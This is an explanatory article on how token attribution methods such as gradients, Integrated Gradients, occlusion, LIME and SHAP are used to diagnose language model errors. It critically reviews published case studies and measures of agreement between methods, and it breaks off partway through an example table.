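# Using Token Attributions to Diagnose Errors in Language Models: Methods and Reliability

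## What is a token attribution, and what is error analysis?

A token attribution is a set of numbers that estimates how much each piece of a text contributed to one output of a language model. Researchers compute it after the model has produced the output, and some use it to find out why an output was wrong. Error analysis is the study of a model's wrong outputs to find out what they have in common and what caused them. People often do it without attributions.

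Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. It uses the embeddings to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible output. A sentiment classifier has one logit for each label, and a model that writes text has one for each token that could come next. A final function (softmax, or the sigmoid when there are only two labels) turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a logit gives, for each number in the embeddings, how fast the logit would change if that number increased slightly.

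### How error analysis ordinarily proceeds

In error analysis, an analyst usually collects outputs that the model got wrong, groups them by what they seem to share, proposes a cause for a group, and tests the proposal. For example, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) includes the film-review line "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the model in the paper's illustration gives that label a probability of only 0.18. An analyst who finds many such lines among the errors might group them as praise followed by "but", and propose that the model gives the praise too much weight. To test this, the analyst could make a counterfactual edit, which is a controlled change such as replacing "handsome" with a neutral word, and see whether the prediction changes.

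Much of the judgement in error analysis goes into grouping the errors. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, warn that the common practice of sorting a small sample of errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions. Their tool lets analysts write explicit rules that pick out a group across the whole dataset. *iSEA* (2022) describes a related pipeline that looks for subsets of the data with a high error rate and then lets a person validate them. For large language models, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) starts from a structured summary of each error, merges the labels of those summaries into broader categories over several rounds, and then assigns every error to one category.

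*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates four things that discussions of model errors tend to run together: the errors observed on a benchmark, the categories researchers choose for them, the underlying failure modes that nobody observes directly, and the interventions engineers can make. The categories depend on how finely researchers sort the errors and are at best a noisy proxy for the failure modes, so assigning an error to a category does not identify its cause. Token attributions are attractive here because they apply to one concrete error and seem to offer evidence about what the model was using when it made that error.

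### The attribution profile

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the most common form of attribution as a vector

$$\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the input and $a_i$ is the estimated importance of token $i$ to the model's prediction. This full list of scores, from one method for one input, is the attribution profile. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the text. Readers often look only at the top-k tokens, meaning the k tokens with the highest scores.

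The methods below are all post-hoc, meaning that an analyst applies them to a model after training. Madsen and colleagues point out that such methods cannot harm the model's performance and that people can apply them retroactively, which an error analyst needs to do because the analysis starts after a failure.

Every profile explains one output, and the choice of output matters in error analysis. Researchers usually explain the score of the correct class, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). *THERMOSTAT* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) explains the output with the highest score, which is the model's prediction. These two outputs differ only when the model is wrong. The analyst can then ask either which tokens supported the correct label or which supported the wrong label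 that the model predicted. In the formulas below, $f$ is the logit of the output the analyst has chosen, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, with components $x_{ij}$.

### How the general methods compute their scores

**Gradient norm.** *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) took this idea from computer vision. The analyst runs the model once forward to get the logit and once backward to get its gradient. That yields one slope for every number in every embedding, so the slopes must still be combined into a single score per token, a step that *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) discusses for all gradient methods. One option, which *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out, is the length of the gradient vector:

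$$a_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

A score of this kind is never negative. It shows that the output is sensitive to a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the output.

**Gradient × input.** Here the analyst multiplies each slope by the embedding value at which it was measured and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

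The result can be positive or negative, though some versions take the absolute value, which removes the sign. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the method as treating the whole network roughly as a linear model.

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures, from the effect of a small change in the input to the input's contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues explain this with two investments. Suppose that capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and that someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But gradient × input is 105,000 dollars for the first investment and only 10,000 for the second, which are their contributions to the final 115,000. An analyst who wants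 to know what produced an error normally needs these contributions.

**Integrated Gradients.** A slope measured at one point can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give $x$ a score of zero, although the output would have been 0 rather than 1 without it. Their remedy is to measure the slope all along the way from a baseline input $b$, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the real input $x$:

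$$a_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - b_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

In the tiny example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

In practice, the analyst chooses a baseline, places $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line between baseline and input, computes the gradient at each point, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the difference between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough in most cases, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The scores should add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness, and if they miss that sum by much, the analyst should use more points. This checks the accuracy of the integration but not the choice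 of baseline, and text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid text input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists other options, including the average embedding and a row of mask tokens.

**Leave-one-out occlusion.** This is the most direct method. The analyst removes one token, or replaces it with a neutral value, runs the model again and records the change:

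$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a variant that measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They propose it explicitly for error analysis, because some words turn out to have negative importance. The model's decision gets better when such a word disappears, so the word is a candidate for what confused it.

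**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replace the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simple one that people can read. The procedure deletes random subsets of words from the input many times and records the model's output for each damaged copy. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Formally it looks for the word weights $w$ that minimise

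$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it still contains, $D$ is a distance (for text, cosine distance), and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. In the original formulation, $f$ is the probability of a class. The weights $w$ are the attribution, and at most $K$ words may have a nonzero weight, which keeps the explanation short. The analyst must choose the number of copies, the width $\sigma$, the cap $K$ and the way of deleting words, and each choice can change the result.

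**Shapley values.** These come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to model inputs under the name SHAP. The effect of adding a token may depend on which other tokens are already there, so the method averages over all possibilities:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

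$F$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ runs over every subset that lacks token $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The scores plus a constant for the empty input must sum to the model's output. A missing feature (here, a token) must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

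The formula doesn't define "absent" for a model that always expects a full input. SHAP handles missing features by averaging the model's output over their possible values. Lundberg and Lee also show that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values when a particular set of weights replaces LIME's distance weights. They call this variant Kernel SHAP.

Other techniques exist, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time.

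### What the methods cost and what access they need

Which methods an analyst can use depends on how many times each method has to run the model and whether the analyst has access to the model's internals.

| Method | Model runs for one input of n tokens | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Gradients |
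| Integrated Gradients | m forward and backward passes, often 20 to 300 | Gradients, and the ability to feed in altered embeddings |
| Occlusion | n + 1 forward passes | Outputs only |
| LIME | One forward pass per damaged copy, often thousands | Outputs only |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ forward passes | Outputs only |
| Shapley values, sampled | About n forward passes per sampled ordering | Outputs only |

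For a review sentence of 20 tokens, occlusion takes 21 runs of the model and exact Shapley values take more than a million, so people usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. LIME's running time depends mostly on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. Feldhus and colleagues used over 10,000 GPU hours to build a public collection of more than 200,000 attribution profiles for text classifiers, or roughly three minutes per profile. They class Integrated Gradients, LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling as computationally demanding, and a close relative of gradient × input as requiring little computation.

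The methods that need only outputs also work on a model behind a commercial interface if the interface returns scores. Some closed models do not show answer probabilities, as Sun mentions. The analyst then cannot do the subtraction in the formulas above and can only check whether the answer changes.

### An example in which the methods agree

The methods look very different on paper, yet there is a case in which most of them give identical results. Take a sentiment score that is a weighted sum of word indicators. Each indicator $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and a score above zero means "positive". Suppose that training has produced these weights for the words in the line from the film review:

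$$f(x) = 2.4\,x_{\text{handsome}} - 0.4\,x_{\text{but}} - 1.0\,x_{\text{unfulfilling}} + 0.3\,x_{\text{suspense}} + 0.2\,x_{\text{drama}}$$

With all five words present, the score is 1.5. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.82 for "positive" and 0.18 for "negative", so the model makes the same mistake as before.

| Word | Weight | Score without the word | Occlusion | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
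| handsome | 2.4 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| but | −0.4 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| unfulfilling | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| suspense | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| drama | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Occlusion gives each token an attribution equal to its weight. Removing "handsome" lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.9, a difference of 2.4, and the other rows work the same way.

Gradient × input gives the same scores. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_{\text{handsome}}$ is 2.4 and the input is 1, so the product is 2.4. For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, the slope is 2.4 at every point on the path from 0 to 1, so the average slope times the distance is also 2.4. All five scores add up to 1.5, which is $f(x) - f(0)$, as completeness requires.

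The Shapley value of "handsome" averages how much the word raises the score when added to each subset of the other four words. Adding it to the empty subset raises the score from 0 to 2.4, adding it to "unfulfilling" alone raises the score from −1.0 to 1.4, and adding it to all four other words raises the score from −0.9 to 1.5. The gain is 2.4 each time, so the average over all 16 subsets is also 2.4. LIME also recovers the weights if it fits this same score, has enough samples, and has a cap K that allows five words.

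The gradient norm is the exception because it drops the signs. "Unfulfilling" ranks second in its column, so a reader could mistake the word for a cause of the wrong answer, when it moved the model towards the right one.

Even here, the agreement depends on how absence is defined and which output is explained. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, SHAP with its usual averages gives $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $E[x_i]$ is the feature's average value. If half of all reviews contain "but", its score is −0.2 rather than −0.4. If the analyst explains the probability of "positive" instead of the logit, the sigmoid makes the output nonlinear, and "handsome" gets 0.36 from gradient × input, 0.51 from Integrated Gradients and 0.53 from occlusion.

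Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, all with a zero baseline, give the same attributions when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They also observed this in a very shallow network for film reviews, in which each word contributed independently of its context. The methods give different attributions when words interact, as in "not good".

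### Faithful and plausible attributions

In the additive model, anyone can check an attribution against the weights. A real language model has no comparable list of weights to check against, so people are tempted to judge an attribution by whether it makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

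An attribution can help users without explaining the model's decision at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, since sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers and help them decide which answers to accept. But the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its decisions, so an engineer couldn't use them to find out why the wrong answers are wrong.

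Error analysis therefore needs attributions that are faithful, not just plausible. According to Bastings and colleagues, plausible highlights may be good enough to help people annotate text, but debugging requires highlights that are faithful to the model's reasoning. When an output is wrong, something in the model's processing has departed from what a competent reader would do, and an attribution that resembles a competent reader's reasoning may hide that departure.

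Sundararajan and colleagues examined a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It correctly predicted a yes/no answer for "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", and a human reader would point to the opening "did" as the reason. Integrated Gradients also gave weight to "charles", which the researchers interpreted as an undesirable correlation the model had learned. A method that highlighted only "did" would have looked more plausible but hidden a likely source of future errors.

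An attribution that looks sensible can also be faithful. Feldhus and colleagues show a pair of contradictory sentences that BERT wrongly labelled as entailment. Occlusion gave little weight to the phrase "can be lost in an instant", which signals the contradiction. ELECTRA labelled the pair correctly, and the same phrase received much higher scores for that model. BERT may well have overlooked the phrase, but the evidence for this is that removing the phrase's tokens barely changed BERT's output, not that the explanation is intuitive.

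An odd-looking attribution is also hard to interpret. If the top-scoring token on a wrong output is a comma, the model may have relied on the comma, or the method may have produced an artefact. Sundararajan and colleagues say they could find no empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Ancona and colleagues add that people who judge heatmaps by eye will favour methods that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

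Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that measures of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor should these measures use human-provided correct labels, since a method has to explain incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the tests' conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

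Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any attribution loses information because it compresses a large computation into a few numbers, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful attributions are for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. For error analysis, attributions need to be faithful on the inputs where the model fails. If a model is right on 90% of a test set, an attribution method could score well on average and still be unreliable on the 10% the model gets wrong.

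## How are attributions used to diagnose errors?

Analysts mainly use attribution profiles to explain a single wrong output, compare errors with correct outputs, look for a cue that recurs across many errors, or predict which new outputs will be wrong. Each use relies on an assumption about how attribution scores relate to the model's mistakes, and published error analyses often leave that assumption unstated.

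Ready-made software produces the profiles. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compare toolkits and report that Captum, a library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, offers gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Inseq is designed for models that generate text, and Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a web application on it in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users explore a model's behaviour visually. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues still had to write their own gradient and occlusion code because the standard libraries only partly support DeBERTa-v3.

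### Explaining one wrong output

Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, used attributions to examine a grammatical error. DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, had to fill in the verb after "The athletes above Barbara", and it gave "approves" a higher logit than "approve". Jumelet split each logit into contributions from the words of the sentence and from the model's fixed internal biases. The plural subject "athletes" did not contribute enough to outweigh the other contributions, and Jumelet takes this to be the source of the error. Comparing the two verbs is close to contrastive attribution, which explains the difference between the scores of two outputs, such as the wrong token and a correct one.

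The inference depends on the profile being faithful for this particular sentence. Jumelet takes the fact that the contributions add up to the logit as some evidence of faithfulness, but many different ways of dividing a logit among the words have the same sum. Better evidence comes from the model's accuracy on many similar sentences. DistilRoBERTa chose the right verb only 32.4% of the time when a plural subject was followed by a singular name. Its accuracy was 81.5% when the subject was singular too, and 85.3% when a singular noun such as "table" replaced the name. So the name seems to interfere. These figures can't show whether the model gives the subject too little weight or the name too much, but a faithful attribution would.

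For attributions to explain an error, its cause must also lie in how the model used the tokens it had. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) analysed the errors of a Llama-2-13b model that they had fine-tuned to detect sarcasm in political threads on Reddit. One post said that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, and someone replied, "I'm officially an atheist now". The model missed the sarcasm. According to SHAP, the mention of the actor pushed the output towards "sarcastic" and the mention of atheism pushed it the other way. The researchers suggest that the model did not know, or did not apply, the fact that Freeman had played God in a film. They may be right, but the SHAP scores are not evidence for this explanation, because the missing fact is not in the input. They could have tested it directly by adding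 the fact to the thread and running the model again.

Gole and Miranskyy also tried a variant of Integrated Gradients, but it mostly highlighted the start-of-text marker and the separators, which they call uninformative. They based their error types on SHAP instead because its profiles were more plausible, which is not evidence that it is more faithful. One person interpreted the SHAP profiles. The errors were sorted into misunderstandings of sarcasm, missing context and wrong labels in the data, but these explanations were not tested further. A wrong label can make a correct output look like an error. For example, the dataset labels the reply "ummmm, awesome!" as sincere, but a model that calls it sarcastic may well be right.

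### Legal-BERT and the four answers

Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022), in *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*, drew a broader conclusion from four profiles, all for a single question. Their dataset has 918 items from a textbook for law students. Each item has a short introduction to a topic, a question and one proposed answer, and the model must decide whether the answer is correct. Their best model was Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. On the 91 test items, it accepted 21 answers, of which 9 were correct, and rejected 9 other correct answers. Its accuracy was 76.9%, below the 80.5% from always choosing the more common label, but it did better on F1, which gives both labels equal weight.

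In the question the researchers examined, Carson sues Herrera over a contract a week before a three-year time limit runs out. A year later, he asks to add a claim under a consumer protection law with a two-year limit. A late claim may "relate back", meaning that a court treats it as part of the original filing. This does not help Carson, because more than two years had already passed when he first sued. Legal-BERT nevertheless accepted all four proposed answers, each with a displayed probability of 1.00.

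| Proposed answer, in short | Actually correct? | Legal-BERT's decision | Overall attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new claim is in time if the judge allows the amendment | No | Correct | −2.91 |
| The new claim relates back, so it is in time | No | Correct | −3.61 |
| The new claim does not relate back, so it is too late | No | Correct | −1.71 |
| The new claim is too late even if it relates back | Yes | Correct | −3.20 |

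To find out why, Bongard and colleagues used Captum to compute attributions and displayed them as heatmaps over the text. They found no similar pattern behind the four decisions, although the answers share much of their vocabulary. They concluded from such inconsistencies that the model "does not comprehensively reason about the answer".

The conclusion is probably right, but the outputs alone support it. The model accepted both that the claim relates back and that it does not, so it cannot have worked out the law. The heatmaps would add evidence only if a model that reasons well produced similar profiles for all four answers, and there is no reason to expect this. The answers make different claims, and a good lawyer would also look at different words in each. Similar profiles could even have been a sign of poor reasoning, for instance if the model accepted any answer that mentioned the limitations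 period.

The pattern may also be missing because of the attribution method. The researchers don't name the Captum algorithm or the baseline input they used. All four overall scores are negative, which is puzzling because the model predicted the label with near certainty. If the researchers used a method with the completeness property, such as Integrated Gradients, a negative total means that the model gave the baseline a higher score for "correct" than it gave the real text. The heatmaps would then explain why the real text scored lower than the baseline, and would help little in explaining why the model accepted the answers.

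The heatmaps cover only the question and the answer, so they may omit part of the input. The error counts (12 wrong acceptances and 9 wrong rejections among 91 items) match the accuracy of the version of Legal-BERT that also read the introduction in chunks and averaged its outputs over them. If that version made the four decisions, the introduction could have contributed to all of them.

A third possibility is that the researchers missed a pattern. They describe no measure of similarity, and each heatmap covers more than a hundred tokens, which can make it hard to use. When Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science students to rate their application, the attribution heatmap got the lowest median score for ease of use, 3 out of 5, though the students answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly. Bongard and colleagues could have correlated the four profiles with one another and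 compared the result with correlations between profiles for unrelated questions. They could also have made a counterfactual edit, such as deleting "not" from an answer, to test whether the model responds to the answer's meaning.

### Comparing errors with correct outputs

Some analysts compare the attribution profiles of false positives and false negatives with those of correct outputs, because a feature that stands out in an error's profile means little if it stands out just as much when the model is right. The comparison works if the cases represent their groups, the analyst explains the same output with the same method throughout, and the groups do not differ in some other way that affects the profiles, such as length.

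Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to make this comparison for harmful content. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly flagged 196 toxic comments, missed 120, and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. They then applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to what they call representative cases, using a "confidence-aware" strategy to avoid borderline predictions. They do not say how many cases they examined or how confident the model had to be. The paper presents SHAP profiles for one true positive and one false positive, and an Integrated Gradients profile for a different comment, a true negative.

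Dhara and Sheth conclude that false positives come from over-reliance on single trigger words, and that false negatives have weak, diffuse attributions because the model fails to capture implicit toxicity. They also conclude that SHAP concentrates on a few explicit words while Integrated Gradients spreads its scores over the context. The attribution profiles in the paper do not establish these conclusions. The two methods are applied to different comments, so the difference in spread could come from the comments. SHAP also concentrated on a few words in the true positive, so concentration does not distinguish errors from correct predictions. The weak attributions in false negatives may partly result from how SHAP scores add up, since a comment that the model scores as harmless has little toxicity to distribute among its words.

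The researchers did not test these conclusions, and they list their reliance on qualitative interpretation as a limitation. They could have replaced the trigger words in the 118 false positives with neutral ones and counted how many predictions changed. They could also have checked how often the same words appear in the 3,566 harmless comments the model classified correctly.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) avoids the problem of selected cases by comparing averages across all 10,000 test samples, including 2,753 false positives and 967 true negatives. The researchers used SHAP to find the features that mattered most to a detector of machine-written text, then compared the averages of the top two. The detector's features were statistics such as the number of paragraphs, which are easier to average than tokens. A difference in averages between the groups is still only a correlation.

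The comparison also depends on putting each output in the right group. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) examines whether models translate gender-neutrally when they should. It uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each part of the prompt contributed to the translation, but only for translations that people had checked, because the automatic judge used elsewhere in the paper could have mistaken a gendered translation for a neutral one.

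### Finding a cue that recurs across errors

A word can get a high attribution score in hundreds of errors simply because it is common in the data. To conclude that the word causes the errors, researchers need to show that the model errs more often when the word is present than on comparable inputs without it, and that changing the word changes the output.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services that detect hate speech. They computed SHAP values for false positives and false negatives from two datasets and averaged them over clusters of similar tokens. Words for social groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", ranked high among the false positives, while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" ranked high among the false negatives. Two of the researchers also sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives by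 type of failure. They judged that a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence caused 27% of the false positives from Microsoft's service, but only 6% of those from Perspective, which a Google subsidiary developed.

These percentages do not independently confirm the SHAP results, because the coders used SHAP to classify the failures. They put a neutral sentence in this category if SHAP highlighted only the group's name. The researchers also did not use a second attribution method or compute profiles for correct outputs, because the errors alone required more than a million queries. Group names are common throughout hate speech datasets, so they would probably appear often in the profiles of correct outputs too.

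A separate experiment in the same paper supports the claim about group names more convincingly, and without relying on SHAP. Hartmann and colleagues made a counterfactual edit to almost 35,000 sentences, replacing only the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority. For most minorities, the minority term produced a higher hate score, though the difference was often small. For "gay", the difference averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

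Google's service had wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims that the researchers expected Muslim terms to have a large effect, but they did not find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible, so the word that seems the obvious cause of a group of errors may not be the one that influences the model's output.

Clinical studies have also proposed recurring cues, but with less evidence. In *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank requests at a Tokyo hospital by urgency. Their best model was off by more than one level on 39 of 204 test requests. They used only SHAP, and they warn that tokens common to all requests can absorb importance and mislead the reader. They adjusted the calculation to reduce this effect.

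However, only one of the three cases that Masayoshi and colleagues present meets their own definition of an error. In that case, a patient with a ruptured aneurysm was scanned before planned surgery. The radiologist assigned level 3, and the model predicted 4.07. "Ruptured" had a high SHAP value, and they suggest that the model may give emergency words too much weight without fully accounting for the context. Yet "preoperative evaluation", the phrase that signals a planned operation, also had a high value, so the model did not simply ignore it. They did not rerun the model without "ruptured". Doing so would have shown whether the word accounts for the overestimate.

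Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared five attribution methods but used only SHAP to analyse errors. Their model sorts medical abstracts into five categories by comparing each abstract with written descriptions of the categories. It recognised 85.7% of the abstracts about cancer but only 6% of those in a catch-all category for general conditions, where the five methods also agreed least. Using SHAP on the errors in that category, the researchers identified oversensitivity to single words and overlap in meaning as recurring causes. With a different method they might have found different causes. The fault may also lie in the descriptions, one of which reads "systemic medical problem without a clearly dominant organ system". Scores for the words of an abstract would not reveal this, but rewriting the descriptions and running the model again could.

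The attributions should also come from the model that made the errors. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses LIME to find the most important words for each class in Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' requests. Most misclassifications were in classes that shared many of these words. LIME and SHAP scores also agreed well (correlation 0.8). But the attributions came from a large language model and the errors from a small one. The overlap shows that some classes have similar vocabularies, which could make them hard for any model, but it doesn't show which words the small model used.

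### Predicting which outputs are wrong

Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, used attributions to flag likely errors on new, unlabeled texts. They trained a network on more than seven million texts to classify sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. They applied occlusion across the training data and averaged the changes in the predicted probabilities to give each word a typical direction and strength. Crowd workers saw the 2,000 strongest positive and negative words, each with a dictionary definition, and judged whether the direction made sense. They reached a verdict on 1,725 words and decided that the model had learned 161 of them wrongly. For example, it treated "netflix" as negative and the restaurant chain "panera" as positive.

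For each new text, Liu and colleagues used LIME to calculate how much of the prediction rested on such words:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{j \in W} c_j}{\sum_{i \in P} c_i}$$

Here $c$ is a word's LIME score for the predicted label, $W$ is the set of wrongly learned words in the text, and $P$ is the set of words that pushed towards the predicted label. The model classified "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive, with scores of 0.576 for "panera", 0.046 for "gives" and −0.159 for "diarrhea", so $e$ is 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.046) = 0.926. For "Panera is good", $e$ is only 0.502, because "good" contributes about as much as "panera". The system flags a text if $e$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

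The premise is that people can recognise a wrongly learned word out of context, and that relying on such a word usually leads to a wrong output. Unlike the premises above, this one is easy to test as a whole, because the analyst can collect the correct labels and count how many flagged predictions are wrong. In a standard test set, 932 tweets contained at least one of the wrongly learned words. With a threshold of 0, the system flagged 48.9% of these, and 67.7% of the flagged predictions were wrong (the system's precision). With a threshold of 0.4, precision rose to 85.9%. On 3,111 tweets the researchers had collected by searching for the 161 words, the same change in threshold raised precision from 70.5% to 90.8%.

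They also compared the system with a simpler method that flags the model's least confident predictions. The table shows the share of top-ranked flags that were real errors.

| Number of flags | Least confident predictions | Attribution-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| 200 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| 300 | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| 400 | 69.2% | 69.8% |

These numbers look less impressive because the classifier's test accuracy was only 46.3%, so flags placed at random would have been right about 54% of the time. The advantage over the simpler method also nearly disappears by 400 flags. Still, the system caught errors that the simpler method would miss. At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier had assigned a probability above 0.7 to its answer in about 40% of the errors caught.

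The flagged words may predict errors without causing them. "Netflix", for example, could just be common in the kind of tweet on which this model does badly. Liu and colleagues could have measured how much LIME contributes by comparing their results with a rule that flags every tweet containing one of the 161 words, but they report no such comparison. Precision did rise with the threshold on both datasets, which suggests that the LIME scores add some information beyond the presence of a suspicious word.

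## How often do attribution methods disagree?

Most of the error analyses described above relied on a single attribution method, so their conclusions depend on whether another method would have highlighted the same tokens. Researchers have compared methods on sentiment and news classifiers, summarizers and, less directly, large language models. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending on the model, the two methods compared and how agreement is measured.

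### How researchers measure agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 also looked at the signs, and 18 looked closely at the order. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore designed measures based on the top features, their order and their signs, rather than the size of their scores.

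Suppose two methods give the profiles $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for the same output. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be their top-k tokens, chosen here by absolute score so that strongly negative tokens count too, and let $r_a(i)$ be the rank of token $i$ in profile $\mathbf{a}$. The simplest measure is the overlap of the top-k tokens, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

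Rank agreement counts a shared token only if it has the same rank in both profiles, and sign agreement counts it only if both scores have the same sign:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{sign}(a_i) = \text{sign}(b_i)\}|}{k}$$

Kendall's tau covers the whole profile instead of the top. It takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods rank the same one higher. If they do so for $C$ pairs and differ on $D$ pairs, and there are no ties, then

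$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.10 means the methods order 55% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Some studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

These measures can give very different verdicts on the same two profiles. Suppose a classifier labels "the plot was thin but charming" as positive, and two methods explain the logit for "positive" with these invented scores:

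| Token | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 6 | 0.15 | 4 |
| plot | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | 6 |
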